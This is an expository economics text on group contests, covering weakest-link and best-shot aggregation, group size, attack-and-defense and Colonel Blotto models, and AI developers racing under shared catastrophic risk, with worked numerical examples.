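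In the all-pay version, several members of a group can be active at once. When members choose their effort at random, nobody knows in advance whose effort will be the highest, so no member's effort is certain to be wasted. With two groups of three and a valuation of 60 for everyone, there are equilibria with one, two or three active members in each group.

| Active members per group | Highest effort anyone makes | Group's expected total effort | Expected payoff of an active member | Expected payoff of an idle member |
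|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 2 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| 3 | 36 | 18 | 24 | none idle |

A group spends less in total when more of its members take part, because each relies on the others. Since both groups cut their spending equally, the odds stay even and the groups as a whole are better off. This free-riding can also let an outsider enter. Among individuals, someone who valued the prize at 50 would stay out of a contest between two players who valued it at 60. If those players were instead groups with two active members each, the outsider could enter and expect a profit.

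Members could also avoid duplicating each other's effort. Barbieri and colleagues describe an equilibrium with two active members per group in which one member always chooses an effort between 0 and 15, while the other does nothing half the time and otherwise chooses between 15 and 45. This reduces the expected duplicated effort from 4 to 3.75, but it lowers the pair's combined payoff from 40 to 37.5 because better-organised groups compete harder.

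### Weakest-link all-pay contests

Team pursuit in speed skating is close to a weakest-link all-pay contest, because a team's time is that of its last skater and the fastest team wins. Chowdhury, Lee and Topolyan (2015), in *The Max-Min Group Contest*, found that fixed choices can be stable in such contests, unlike in the other all-pay contests. If everyone in both groups values the prize at 60, it is an equilibrium for them all to choose the same effort, at any level from 0 to 30. The groups tie, so each member has an even chance of a prize worth 60. Someone who did slightly less would lose that chance, and someone who did more would not help the group, because its result would still depend on their colleagues' lower effort.

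In these equilibria, both groups must choose the same effort level. In the lottery, one group could settle at 5 and the other at 2, but in the all-pay contest the losing group would give up. The equilibria also depend on members being unable to make agreements. If the members of one group could agree to raise their effort slightly, they would win for certain, so no tie would be an equilibrium.

With more than two groups, one member who places a low value on the prize can limit effort in every active group. The highest stable effort level is the lowest valuation in any active group, divided by the number of active groups. Suppose one group has valuations of 30 and 60, another has 60, 90 and 120, and a third has 60 and 60. If all three compete, nobody can spend more than 10 in such an equilibrium. If the first group stays out, the limit for the other two rises to 30.

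Members may also randomise their effort in equilibrium. Each member's effort might be wasted because a colleague has chosen a lower one, so each is willing to do little or nothing some of the time. In some equilibria, every member of one group makes a fixed effort while the members of the other sometimes match it and sometimes do nothing. Equilibrium effort can therefore range from zero to an amount that uses up the whole value of the prize. These results assume that both groups follow the same rule, so they do not cover a contest between a defender with several weak points and an attacker who needs only one success.

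### Does a larger group do better?

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that the larger a group is, the further it falls short of providing the best amount of a collective good. In contests, this became the group-size paradox, the idea that larger groups may be less likely to win. The military theorist Carl von Clausewitz had held almost the opposite view, writing that modern war offered no example of an army defeating one twice its size.

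When groups compete for a shared prize under the additive rule with linear costs, a group's total effort does not depend on how many members it has. Its chance of winning is therefore the same at any size, contrary to both views. A larger group does fall further short of the effort that would be best for it, because more people would gain from a win.

Olson's conclusion does hold if the winners have to divide the prize. Under Cheikbossian and Fayat's formulas, a group of nine competing against a group of two for a fixed sum of money would win only 18% of the time, because each of the nine would receive a ninth of the money. Rising costs of effort favor the larger group, which can spread the work more thinly. If the prize is shared and the cost rises with the square of effort, the nine would win 68% of the time.

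In Kolmar and Rommeswinkel's 2011 paper, the effect of size for groups of identical members depends on two features of the aggregation rule. The first is whether the same total effort counts for more when more people supply it. If it does, size helps. For example, a march of 100,000 people for one hour may attract more attention than one of 10,000 people for ten hours. The second is whether doubling everyone's effort doubles the group's effective effort. If effective effort less than doubles, a large group can lose even when the first feature favours it. When neither feature favours either side, adding an identical member changes nothing. The published version, *Group size and group success in conflicts* (2020), extends the analysis to prizes that are partly shared and partly divided.

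When members value the prize differently, the effect of adding a member depends on the newcomer's valuation. Under the CES rule with the two n's, a newcomer to the 60/30/30 group raises the group's chance of winning only if the newcomer values the prize at more than 60 when γ is 1, more than 40 when γ is ½, and more than about 36 as γ falls without limit. Under the strict weakest-link rule, no newcomer can raise that chance in the best common equilibrium. A newcomer with a valuation of 30 or more leaves it unchanged, while one with a valuation of 20 lowers it by reducing everyone's effort.

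Large groups tend to be at a disadvantage in weakest-link contests because their lowest valuation is likely to be lower. Suppose a group of two faces a group of nine in a lottery contest, and each person's valuation is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The expected lowest and highest valuations are 33 and 67 in the group of two, and 10 and 90 in the group of nine. Averaged over all draws, the group of nine wins about 28% of contests under the weakest-link rule, if both groups reach the best common equilibrium. It wins about 59% under the additive rule with linear costs, or under the best-shot rule if the members with the highest valuations exert the effort.

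The larger group loses under the weakest-link rule because it is more likely to include someone who cares little about winning. If all eleven people valued the prize at 50, the groups would be evenly matched under all three rules, but the larger group would still spend more in total under the weakest-link rule. Each person would spend 12.5, which comes to 112.5 for the group of nine and 25 for the group of two.

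In all-pay contests, however, size alone can sometimes matter. In a weakest-link contest between a group of two and a group of three, where every member values the prize at 60, the groups still have equal chances in the stable ties. But in one randomised equilibrium that Chowdhury and colleagues describe, each member of the larger group makes no effort a third of the time. At least one of the three is therefore idle in 70% of contests, and the smaller group wins 88% of all contests.

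Under the best-shot rule, a group's chance of winning an all-pay contest depends on how many members are active in each group. If everyone values the prize equally, a group with one active member beats a group with two 58% of the time and a group with nine 62% of the time. Its chance never exceeds about 63%, however many rivals are active. Having more active members is therefore a disadvantage, which a large group avoids if only one of its members is active.

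Ostriches are an example of the opposite result. Kolmar and Rommeswinkel cite a 1980 study by Bertram, which found that each bird spent less time with its head up in a larger group, but at least one head was up more of the time. One alert bird can warn all the others, so the larger group was better protected. March and Sahm (2021) report in *Parochial altruism and the absence of the group size paradox* that large groups also usually win more often than small ones in laboratory contests, even where theory predicts otherwise.

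### Choosing a rule to draw out effort

A sports federation can add up team members' scores, as in archery, count only the best score, as in fourball golf, or count only the worst, as in team pursuit. Lee and Song ask which rule an organiser should choose to get the most effort from contestants. An organiser might want more effort because it helps to sell tickets.

In their model of two-member groups, v and w are the valuations of the strong and the weak member, and k is the exponent in the cost function. The organiser counts each unit of the weak member's effort as worth α units of the strong member's. An organiser who mainly wants to show off the stars has an α below 1, and one who prizes teamwork may have an α above 1. Among the CES rules, in the plain form, the best choice is

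γ = [ln(v/w) + k · ln(1/α)] / [ln(v/w) + ln(1/α)]

for any α between 0 and v/w. If α is 1, the answer is the additive rule. A lower α calls for a better-shot rule, which lets the weak member free-ride so that the strong member has to do more. A higher α calls for a weaker-link rule, and the choice approaches the weakest-link rule as α approaches v/w.

The next table uses two groups, each with valuations of 60 and 30, and a cost of x²/15 for x units of effort.

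| Rule | When Lee and Song's formula selects it | Strong member's effort | Weak member's effort | Group's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-shot, strong member active | Not selected | 10.6 | 0 | 10.6 |
| Better-shot, γ = 1.5 | α = 0.5 | 10 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| Additive, γ = 1 | α = 1 | 8.7 | 4.3 | 13.0 |
| Weaker-link, γ = −0.41 | α = 1.5 | 7.3 | 5.5 | 12.7 |
| Strict weakest-link, best common equilibrium | Not selected | 7.5 | 7.5 | 15 |

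Each group wins half the time under every one of these rules, so the extra effort benefits the organiser and only costs the contestants.

The last row is a problem for Lee and Song's advice. According to their formula, an organiser with an α of 1 should choose the additive rule, which draws 13 units from each group. But the strict weakest-link rule draws 15 if members reach the best common equilibrium, as Lee and Song assume they do under that rule. The formula doesn't account for this because it compares only the CES rules, and effort jumps upward at the strict minimum. Choosing the strict rule is risky, though, because everyone doing nothing is also an equilibrium under it.

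## When defenders depend on the weakest and attackers on the best

Firms that secretly fix prices in several countries each spend money on hiding the agreement, while competition authorities spend money on looking for it. One careless firm can expose the whole cartel, and one authority's successful investigation is enough for all of them. The firms therefore follow the weakest-link rule and the authorities the best-shot rule. Chowdhury and Topolyan use this example to introduce contests in which the two sides combine effort differently. They call the authorities attackers and the firms defenders, so the labels don't indicate who is in the right. The same organisation can also be an attacker in one contest and a defender in another. Intelligence agencies are attackers when they hunt a terrorist network, because only one of them has to uncover it, and defenders when terrorists plan attacks,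 because they have to stop every attack.

Two situations fit the idea that a defender must always succeed and an attacker only once. Several defenders may each supply part of a single defence, and each decides how much to spend, as the firms do. Or one defender may have to hold several targets, as a power company guards its substations. Kovenock and Roberson (2017) note in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets* that the first situation raises coordination problems within a group that a single decision-maker does not face. A single decision-maker must instead cover every target from one budget. In a lottery contest, adding a tenth equally motivated defender need not weaken a shared defence, whereas adding a tenth target does weaken a lone defender.

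### Several defenders of one defence

The defenders' effective effort, y, is the lowest effort any defender makes, and the attackers' effective effort, x, is the highest effort any attacker makes. In a lottery contest, the defence holds with probability y/(x + y).

As in a contest between two best-shot groups, only one attacker is active. If that attacker values the prize at a, the best reply to the defence is the same as in the two-player contest:

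x = √(ay) − y

The defenders all make the same effort, as usual under the weakest-link rule, and the common level is stable as long as the last unit is worth its cost to the defender with the lowest valuation, v:

v · x/(x + y)² ≥ 1

Substituting the attacker's effort into this condition gives y ≤ av²/(a + v)². Every positive level up to that limit is an equilibrium, and the limit itself is the best common equilibrium. There the attacker spends a²v/(a + v)², and the defence holds with probability

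v/(v + a)

This is the formula for two players, with the least interested defender on one side and the active attacker on the other.

Suppose there are five defenders and everyone on both sides values the prize at 100. Each side's effective effort is 25, and each has an even chance of winning. The five defenders exert 125 in total, while the attackers exert 25. Each defender and the active attacker expect a payoff of 25, while each idle attacker expects 50.

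If one defender's valuation falls to 25, the efforts become 4 for each defender and 16 for the attacker, and the defence holds 20% of the time. The other four defenders still value the prize at 100, but their expected payoffs fall from 25 to 16. A defender who values the prize at 100 but can exert at most 4 units of effort has the same effect on the outcome.

Low expectations can do as much damage as a lack of interest. Even if everyone's valuation is 100, all five defenders spending 4 is also an equilibrium, because each expects the others to spend 4. The attacker again replies with 16 and wins 80% of the time. An observer who saw only the efforts and results could not tell whether the defence had one indifferent member or five keen members who expected little of one another. The remedies would differ, because keen members would need only to agree to spend more.

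Total peace is not an equilibrium here, because a single attacker can start a fight and will if the defence is zero. It is an equilibrium when both groups follow the weakest-link rule, since nobody can then start a fight alone.

Lee's idea of subsidising the weakest member works well in this example. If the four keen defenders together pay three quarters of the fifth's costs, the fifth behaves like someone with a valuation of 100. Everyone spends 25, and the odds return to even. After paying about 4.7 each towards the subsidy, the four still see their expected payoffs rise from 16 to 20.3, and the fifth's rises from 1 to 6.25.

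### Which attacker acts

The attackers may also free-ride, which can help the defence. Suppose two attackers value the prize at 100 and 60, and every defender values it at 100. If only the attacker who values it at 60 is active, that attacker exerts an effort of 14.1 and each defender exerts 23.4. The defence then holds 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% if only the other attacker were active. The other attacker has no reason to step in, because it expects to gain 37.5 by doing nothing and only 26.6 by joining the attack.

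Here too, an attacker can never leave the work to a colleague who values the prize less than a quarter as much. Chowdhury and Topolyan give a separate test for the best common equilibrium, in which a colleague with valuation w can be the active attacker if w is at least a²/(a + v), where a is now the highest valuation among the attackers. The two results conflict. If the defenders value the prize at 900 and the attackers at 100 and 10, the second test would allow the stronger attacker to rely on the weaker, which the first result rules out. The limit from the earlier section on best-shot contests, (1 + √p)², where p is the attackers' chance of winning, is safer to use.

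Changing the attackers' rule makes little difference. If their efforts add up, as they might when agencies search separate territories, and costs are linear, only the attacker with the highest valuation exerts any effort. The efforts and odds in the best common equilibrium are then the same as when that attacker acts under the best-shot rule. The only difference is that the attackers can no longer rely on someone weaker.

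Changing the defenders' rule matters much more. If protection depends on the sum of their efforts, the defender with the highest valuation sets its level. In the example with one indifferent defender, the other four would spend 25 in total and defend successfully half the time, whereas under the weakest-link rule the five spend 20 in total and succeed a fifth of the time.

### When the higher effort always wins

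Chowdhury and Topolyan (2016), in *Best-shot Versus Weakest-link in Political Lobbying*, replace the lottery with an all-pay contest. In one of their examples, car makers lobby against environmental groups. They suggest the car makers' case may be only as good as the weakest part of their technology, while the environmental groups' case is as good as their strongest evidence of damage.

Defenders do much worse in the all-pay contest. An attacker who knew the level of the defence could always beat it with slightly more effort, so the defenders have to choose their efforts at random. But defenders who randomise separately cannot match one another's efforts, and the attackers need only beat the lowest.

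In one example, two attackers face two defenders, and all four value the prize at 100. Among the equilibria in which members of the same group behave alike, the best for the defenders has all four people drawing their efforts from the same distribution, which runs from 0 to 33 and averages 16.7. The defenders win only if they have the two highest draws. Six pairs of people could have these draws, and each pair is equally likely, so the defenders' chance is one in six. With three people on each side, it falls to one in twenty, and with five, to one in 252. The defenders' expected payoff is zero in every case.

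A larger group of defenders also contains more people who do nothing. If five defenders face two attackers and all valuations are equal, each defender is idle at least 60% of the time. All five are active at once in at most about 1% of contests.

### Making the weakest do more

Varian examined how fines and legal standards could change how much people contribute to a computer system's reliability. In the main model, people's efforts raise the chance that the system works, and there is no attacker. Each person weighs the benefit of a working system against the cost of their own effort. As in contests between groups, reliability depends on the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost under the additive rule, and on the person with the lowest ratio under the weakest-link rule. Varian treats the best-shot rule like the additive one, which sets aside the equilibria in which someone other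 than the person with the highest ratio acts.

Suppose a working system is worth 100 to each of two people, and that it works with probability x/(x + 16) when effective effort is x. A unit of effort costs the first person 1 and the second person 4.

| Rule | Chance of working if each person decides alone | Chance that maximises their combined payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 60% | 72% |
| Weakest-link | 20% | 37% |

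Even the best joint decision produces a less reliable system under the weakest-link rule, because each unit of effective effort requires a unit from each person and so costs 5 instead of 1. But Varian finds that when everyone has the same costs and benefits, people deciding alone choose the right effort under this rule, no matter how many there are. Differences between people create the shortfall in the best common equilibrium.

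The legal remedy also depends on the rule. Under the additive rule, a court can make the person with the lower cost pay for the other's losses whenever the system fails. That person then has 200 at stake and chooses the effort that is best for both. The other is compensated for any failure and so stops making an effort, which does no harm because the best joint plan needs none from them.

Under the weakest-link rule the same remedy would fail badly, because a fully compensated person who did nothing would reduce the effective effort to zero. Varian instead proposes a negligence rule, under which a court sets a standard of care and only someone who falls below it has to pay for the other person's losses. In the example, the standard would be 9.3 units of effort from each person. Both would also know what to expect from each other, which helps them avoid the equilibria with less effort. However,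 the expected payoff of the person with high costs falls from 4 to slightly below zero, while the other's rises from 16 to 27.5. A standard that is good for the group may therefore need to be combined with compensation.

### One defender with many targets

Clark and Konrad's *Asymmetric Conflict* (2007) models a contest in which one defender has to hold every front and one attacker needs to win only one. Each front, or target, is a separate lottery contest. In *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018) describe the equilibrium and prove that it is unique.

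Let v now be what holding all n targets is worth to the defender, and a what taking at least one is worth to the attacker. If v is at least (n − 1)a, the defender protects every target equally and each holds with probability v/(v + a). The chance that they all hold is

[v/(v + a)]ⁿ

If v is smaller than (n − 1)a, the defender sometimes surrenders without spending anything. It fights with probability v/[(n − 1)a], and when it does, each target holds with probability (n − 1)/n. The defender's expected payoff is zero.

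When there are ten targets and both sides value success at 100, the defender fights only 11% of the time. When it does, it spends about 35 in total and holds all ten targets 35% of the time, so the defence succeeds in 3.9% of contests overall. The attacker spends less than 4. To have an even chance, the defender would need to value success about 14 times as much as the attacker does.

Clark and Konrad found that, with enough targets, a defender can expect no net gain even if it has an advantage at each one. For example, if one unit of defence counted for as much as three units of attack and both sides valued winning equally, the defender's expected payoff would be zero with four or more targets.

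The attacker in this model strikes every target, because a small first effort against an untouched target raises the chance of a breach more than the same effort added to an attack already under way.

Kovenock and Roberson reach the opposite conclusion for an all-pay contest at each target. In their model, the attacker strikes at most one target, chosen at random. If v is below na, the attacker always strikes, with a force that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to v/n. The defender gives up with probability 1 − v/(na) and otherwise protects every target with amounts drawn from the same range. In one equilibrium the defender draws a single random amount and puts it on every target. A second strike is then pointless, because a force that gets through at one target would get through at any of them. With ten targets and equal valuations, the defence holds 5% of the time. In laboratory tests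 by Kovenock and colleagues, attackers often struck a single target even under the lottery, where the theory predicts that they strike every target.

The table shows the chance of a successful defence when everyone has a valuation of 100. The first column of results assumes the best common equilibrium.

| Number of defenders or targets | Several defenders, one lottery | One defender, a lottery at each target | One defender, an all-pay contest at each target |
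|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 5 | 50% | 8% | 10% |
| 10 | 50% | 4% | 5% |

Much of the difference arises because ten defenders with valuations of 100 each have 1,000 at stake between them, while the lone defender has 100. If the lone defender's valuation is 1,000, the chance of holding ten targets rises to 39% under the lottery and 50% in the all-pay contest. The rest of the gap under the lottery arises because the attacker gets ten separate draws.

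In all-pay contests, a single decision-maker can do far better than a group. Suppose one attacker and two defenders each value the prize at 100, and the defenders choose their efforts separately. If the defenders behave alike, the defence holds at most one time in twelve. A single defender with 200 at stake would hold both targets half the time, because one person can use the same random amount of effort at both.

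### Fixed budgets and Colonel Blotto

In some contests, neither side can save unused resources. A security team with a fixed number of staff hours, for example, only has to decide where to use them. Mathematicians call this kind of problem a Colonel Blotto game. In the game, which Émile Borel first described in 1921, two players divide their forces between battlefields, and the larger force wins each one. In the usual version, each player tries to maximize the total value of the battlefields it wins. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) surveys these games for control engineers and includes the case where the defender must win every battlefield and the attacker only one.

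Let D be the defender's budget, A the attacker's and n the number of targets. The defender's chance of holding them all is

D/(2nA) if D is less than nA, and 1 − nA/(2D) if D is nA or more

The defender draws one random amount and puts that same amount on every target, while the attacker concentrates on one target picked at random. Because each unit of protection must be repeated at all n targets, a defense budget of D provides only D/n units of protection. The result is the same as in a contest over one target against an attacker with n times the budget.

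With ten targets and equal budgets, the defence succeeds 5% of the time. This rises to 50% if the defender has ten times the attacker's budget, and to 90% with 50 times. With 100 targets, a 90% chance of success requires 500 times the attacker's budget. The budget needed for a given chance of success grows in proportion to the number of targets, which Paarporn and Marden consider a hard constraint for anyone running large infrastructure on limited resources.

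The formula depends on the convenient assumption that each side has to keep within its budget only on average, so an attacker can in effect save up for an occasional strike larger than its budget. If both budgets were strict limits and ties went to the defender, a defender with ten times the attacker's budget could match the attacker's whole force at each of the ten targets and would never lose. Under the looser assumption, the same defender loses half the time. The result therefore depends heavily on whether an attacker can surprise the defender with such a large strike.

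### Backups and layers

Each target so far has had a single line of defence. Kovenock and Roberson also consider networks in which some targets back one another up, so an attacker has to defeat all of them to do any damage, and the defender needs to hold only one. The defender also needs only one success when an intruder must pass several barriers one after another.

Their measure of how exposed the defender is counts each target without a backup as 1 and each set of k interchangeable targets as 1/k. The defender's relative strength is then

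α = v/(a × exposure)

Their results imply that the whole network survives with probability α/2 if α is below 1, and 1 − 1/(2α) otherwise. Ten targets without backups have an exposure of 10, which gives a 5% chance of survival when valuations are equal. Adding one backup for each target halves the exposure to 5 and doubles the chance of survival to 10%. Raising that chance to 50% would take ten copies of each target. The attacker strikes at most one set of copies and has to attack every copy in it, while the defender guards at most one copy in each set, without revealing which.

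Networks with alternative routes follow a similar logic. Paarporn and Marden describe a defender who needs at least one safe path from a source to a destination, and an attacker who must cut every path. In a related model of networks that must stay connected, Kovenock and Roberson (2015) find that the attacker strikes one randomly chosen minimal set of points whose loss would disconnect the network.

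Backups help this much because in the model they are free and the attacker must defeat each one separately. If a single flaw opens every copy, the copies count as one target. A later section covers field evidence from computer security that bears on how often this happens.

People can also undermine backups by relying on them. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) shows that free-riding can make a system with more redundancy less reliable, for example when an organisation assigns several staff to a job that any one of them could do. Suppose any one person's check prevents a failure, and each person would lose five times as much from a failure as from checking. Someone working alone will always check. If two people share the job and each decides at random, as they do in one equilibrium, there is a 4% chance that neither checks. With three people the chance that nobody checks is 9%, and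 it approaches 20% as more people share the job. Naming one person as responsible would avoid the problem.

### When the attacker can see the defence

In all of these models, both sides choose at the same time. Kovenock and Roberson argue that this assumption suits settings such as border patrols, where the defender can hide its forces or move them quickly and at random. It fits less well where a defence is large, slow to change and easy to inspect.

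If the attacker sees the defenders' effort before responding, strong defenders gain and weak ones lose. In the earlier lottery contest, several defenders face an attacker with a valuation of 100. When the lowest defender valuation is also 100, moving first makes no difference, and the odds stay even. When it is 200, the defenders can each raise their effort to 100, and the attacker gives up. If both sides moved at once, the defence would hold only two thirds of the time.

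When the lowest valuation is 25, visibility reduces the chance of holding from 20% to 12.5%. The indifferent defender knows that a smaller defence will draw a smaller attack, and so cuts effort from 4 to about 1.6. This raises the indifferent defender's expected payoff from 1 to 1.6 but lowers that of a colleague with a valuation of 100 from 16 to 10.9.

In an all-pay contest, a lone defender whose defence is visible must either protect every target fully or give up. An attacker with a valuation of 100 will attack any target with less than 100 spent on it, so protecting ten targets costs 1,000. A defender with only 900 at stake gives up, although a hidden, randomised defence would have held 45% of the time. With 2,000 at stake, the visible defence costs 1,000 and always holds, while the hidden one costs 500 on average and holds 75% of the time. The defender's expected payoff is 1,000 either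 way, but third parties who would suffer from a breach should prefer the visible defence.

In their all-pay paper, Chowdhury and Topolyan remark that the equilibria still hold when the groups move one after the other. That can be true only if the second group does not see what the first has done.

Chowdhury and Topolyan (2025), in *The attack-and-defense conflict with the gun-and-butter dilemma*, report a finding by Bose and Konrad (2020) that defenders who protect separate prizes compete to avoid being the weak target. A burglar alarm that sends the burglar next door is an everyday example. This competition disappears when attackers cannot observe the defences. Kovenock and Roberson cite a similar result from Acemoglu and colleagues (2016), in which people who each protect their own part of a network spend too much on security. In a shared weakest-link defence, nobody has this incentive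 to divert attacks to others, because a breach anywhere harms everyone.

### Uncertainty, and what the models hold fixed

The models also assume that everyone knows everyone else's valuation. In a shared defence, doubt about colleagues' effort can be enough to lower a defender's own. A defender with a valuation of 100 who faces an attack of 25 and is sure that colleagues will spend 25 does best to spend 25 too. If the same defender thinks there is an even chance that somebody will spend only 4, any effort above 4 is worth half as much, and the best reply falls to about 10. If a few defenders have such doubts, they can bring about the low effort they feared.

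A lone defender may know more than the attacker about which targets are vulnerable. Kovenock and Roberson point to Robert Powell's work on the resulting dilemma. The defender wants to protect the most vulnerable target, but extra guards would show the attacker which one it is. Paarporn and Marden list incomplete information and sequential moves among the field's open problems.

The value of the prize may not be fixed either. In the 2025 model by Chowdhury and Topolyan, the attacker wants the defender's wealth, and every unit the defender spends on arms leaves less of it to take. If the defender starts with 100 and costs are equal, the defender spends 27.6 on arms and a sufficiently wealthy attacker spends 17.1. The defence then holds 62% of the time, compared with 50% when the prize is fixed at 100.

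*Asymmetric Conflicts with Endogenous Dimensionality* (Kovenock, Mauboussin and Roberson, 2010) models a Blotto game in which both sides can add targets, called battlefields, before they fight. When the gap in resources is large enough, the weaker side adds battlefields to stretch the stronger side's forces, while the stronger side never adds any.

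## Models of AI developers whose least careful member sets the risk

The defenders in the previous section all wanted the same outcome, and carelessness only saved them effort. AI developers instead compete for a private prize, such as control of a market or a military advantage, and a developer that takes fewer precautions may be more likely to win it. If its system then causes a catastrophe, its rivals suffer too. These models have no separate attacker because the danger comes from the developers' own products.

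Safety therefore follows the weakest-link rule, so everyone has only as much protection as the least careful developer provides. But each developer competes for the prize alone, and loosening its own precautions improves its odds. On Hirshleifer's island, building a low dyke saved the owner some work, whereas a developer that takes fewer precautions also gains an advantage over its rivals.

### Polborn's model

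Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, gives a simple version of this problem. Each of n developers chooses a level xᵢ for its technology, where a higher level means less restraint. For an AI system, xᵢ might measure how much the system is allowed to do independently.

The technology causes a catastrophe beyond some threshold on this scale, but nobody knows where it is. F(x) is the probability that the threshold is no higher than x. The developer who chooses the highest value of x, m, is the weakest link, and the probability of a catastrophe is F(m).

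If there is no catastrophe, the developers compete for the prize, and looser restrictions make a developer stronger. Winning is worth vᵢ to developer i, and a catastrophe costs every developer 1. A valuation of 0.1 therefore means that the prize is worth a tenth of what the developer would lose in a catastrophe. Developer i's expected payoff is

[1 − F(m)] · vᵢ · xᵢᵈ/(x₁ᵈ + x₂ᵈ + … + xₙᵈ) − F(m)

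The exponent d, called the decisiveness of the contest, sets how much a lead in strength improves the odds. When d is 1, the model is a lottery contest. A developer whose restrictions are 10% looser than its only rival's wins 52% of the time when d is 1, 57% when d is 3 and 95% when d is 30.

In the model, all danger comes from competition, because restraint has no drawback in itself and a developer without rivals would take no risk.

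Polborn's historical example is the race for the atomic bomb. In 1942, physicists in the United States and Germany worried that a nuclear explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American project, at first thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to run any such risk, which corresponds to a valuation of zero in the model. He later agreed to go ahead if the risk was below about three in a million, which implies a small positive valuation.

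### Why the keenest developer sets the level for everyone

A developer that is stricter than a rival could loosen its restrictions to match the rival's and win more often without adding to the danger, because the least careful developer already sets the risk. In any equilibrium in which developers make fixed choices, they are therefore all equally loose, even if some fear a catastrophe much more than others.

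A level of care shared by all developers is stable only if none of them wants to be less careful. The developer who values winning most has the most to gain from taking less care, so if that developer is content with the level, all of them are. The level therefore depends on the developer who values winning most, because carelessness helps a developer win, whereas in the weakest-link contests between groups, winning took effort and the member who valued it least set the level.

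A cautious developer can face a much higher risk of catastrophe when its rival is less cautious. Suppose two developers have valuations of 0.1 and 0.001, decisiveness is 3, and risk rises in proportion to looseness. Both settle at a 6.7% risk of catastrophe. If both had valuations of 0.001, the risk would be less than 0.1%. The cautious developer accepts the higher risk because restraint would reduce its chance of winning without making anyone safer.

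As in other weakest-link games, there can be many equilibria. In one of them, which always exists, every developer abandons restraint altogether, since no developer can make the world safer alone. Polborn concentrates on the least dangerous equilibrium, which all the developers prefer, and notes, as Varian did, that it is the only equilibrium if they choose in turn.

Like Hirshleifer's islanders, Polborn's developers cannot rely on anyone else to make up for their own neglect. But because the developers are rivals, each also gains from being slightly less careful than the others, which weakens Hirshleifer's hopeful result. The islanders would build dykes as high as anyone wanted if dykes cost nothing, while the developers give up some safety even when it has no direct cost.

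### A worked example with two and five developers

Suppose the risk of catastrophe rises in a straight line from zero as restrictions loosen, and every developer values the prize at 0.1. Let R be the risk at the level they all choose. If one developer loosens its restrictions by a further 1%, its chance of winning rises by about d(n − 1)/n² percentage points, and the risk rises by 1% of R. A catastrophe would cost that developer 1, plus the v/n it could otherwise expect to win. The gain and the loss balance when

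R/(1 − R) = d · v · (n − 1)/[n² · (1 + v/n)]

With two developers and a decisiveness of 3, the right-hand side is 0.3/4.2, or about 0.071, which gives a risk of 6.7%. The steepness of the line does not change this result, because developers facing a steeper risk tighten their restrictions in proportion.

| Developers | Decisiveness | Risk from the formula | Lowest risk in any equilibrium with fixed choices |
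|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 30 | 42% | 42% |
| 5 | 3 | 4.5% | 4.7% |
| 5 | 30 | 32% | 38% |

The last two columns differ for five developers because the formula covers only small changes. At a common risk of 32%, one of the five could loosen its restrictions until the risk was 34%. Its chance of winning would rise from 20% to 61%, and its expected payoff from −0.306 to −0.300. The 32% level therefore fails Polborn's full equilibrium condition, which rules out gains from changes of any size. The lowest level that meets this condition is about 38%. The two-developer figures also meet it.

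All these figures also hold only if a developer with no restraint would create a greater risk than the one shown. Otherwise, competition leads every developer to drop all restraint. If doing so carried a 30% risk, for instance, two developers would do it whenever decisiveness was above 18. Polborn proves that for any valuations, however small, some degree of decisiveness makes complete recklessness the only equilibrium.

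Everyone loses from this competition. With two developers and a decisiveness of 3, each expects a payoff of −0.02. If both kept the risk close to zero, each would still win half the time and expect about 0.05. At a decisiveness of 30, each expects −0.39.

Developers in Polborn's model are more careful when a catastrophe would be worse. Doubling the loss has the same effect on their choices as halving the prize, and reduces the risk from 6.7% to 3.5% when two developers compete at a decisiveness of 3. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that the size of the loss has no deterrent effect in a race where nearly all the gains go to the winner, because the loss appears in every player's payoff and cancels out. It can cancel only if a developer faces the same loss whatever it chooses. In Polborn's model, the least careful developer raises the risk to itself by taking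 even less care, so some deterrence remains.

### Why two rivals are the worst case

In Polborn's model, adding a second developer makes a safe situation dangerous, but adding more developers then reduces the danger. This is because the term (n − 1)/n², where n is the number of developers, falls from ¼ for two developers to 2/9 for three and 4/25 for five. A small lead is less likely to decide the contest when there are many rivals, so a developer gains less by cutting corners. Its loss in a catastrophe, however, would be the same no matter how many others were affected.

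An opposing effect is that with more rivals, each developer expects to win less often and so has a little less to lose. Polborn shows that this effect is the weaker one as long as no developer values the prize at more than 1. This condition is mild, because a developer who values the prize at exactly 1 would accept a coin toss between winning it and causing the catastrophe.

The proof is incomplete because it relies on the same small-change condition that failed for five developers. The ranking still holds in the example, but the difference is smaller than the formula suggests. At a decisiveness of 30, going from two developers to five lowers the risk from 42% to 38%.

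Polborn also considers developers who have to pay to push the technology further, instead of just removing restrictions. A developer with much less to gain than the others may then stay behind them. If the developers are similar enough, they still all choose the same level, and the keenest developer still determines how high that level can be.

### When only the winner's safety counts

Polborn assumes every developer ends up with a product, so any of them could cause the catastrophe. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, assume the race ends when one team builds the first powerful AI. Only that team's precautions then matter, so a careless team that loses does no harm.

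Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own successful AI at 1, a rival's at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

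Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s · e more than losing. But the team also becomes more likely to cause a disaster if it wins, which costs it ε/n on average. These balance at

s = μ/(e · n)

or at full safety if that figure is above 1. The next table gives the probability of disaster for μ = 2 and e = 1, under three assumptions about what the teams know.

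| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

The race is more dangerous when teams know how capable they or their rivals are, because they can tell when cutting safety would help them. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it, and a leader that sees a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead.

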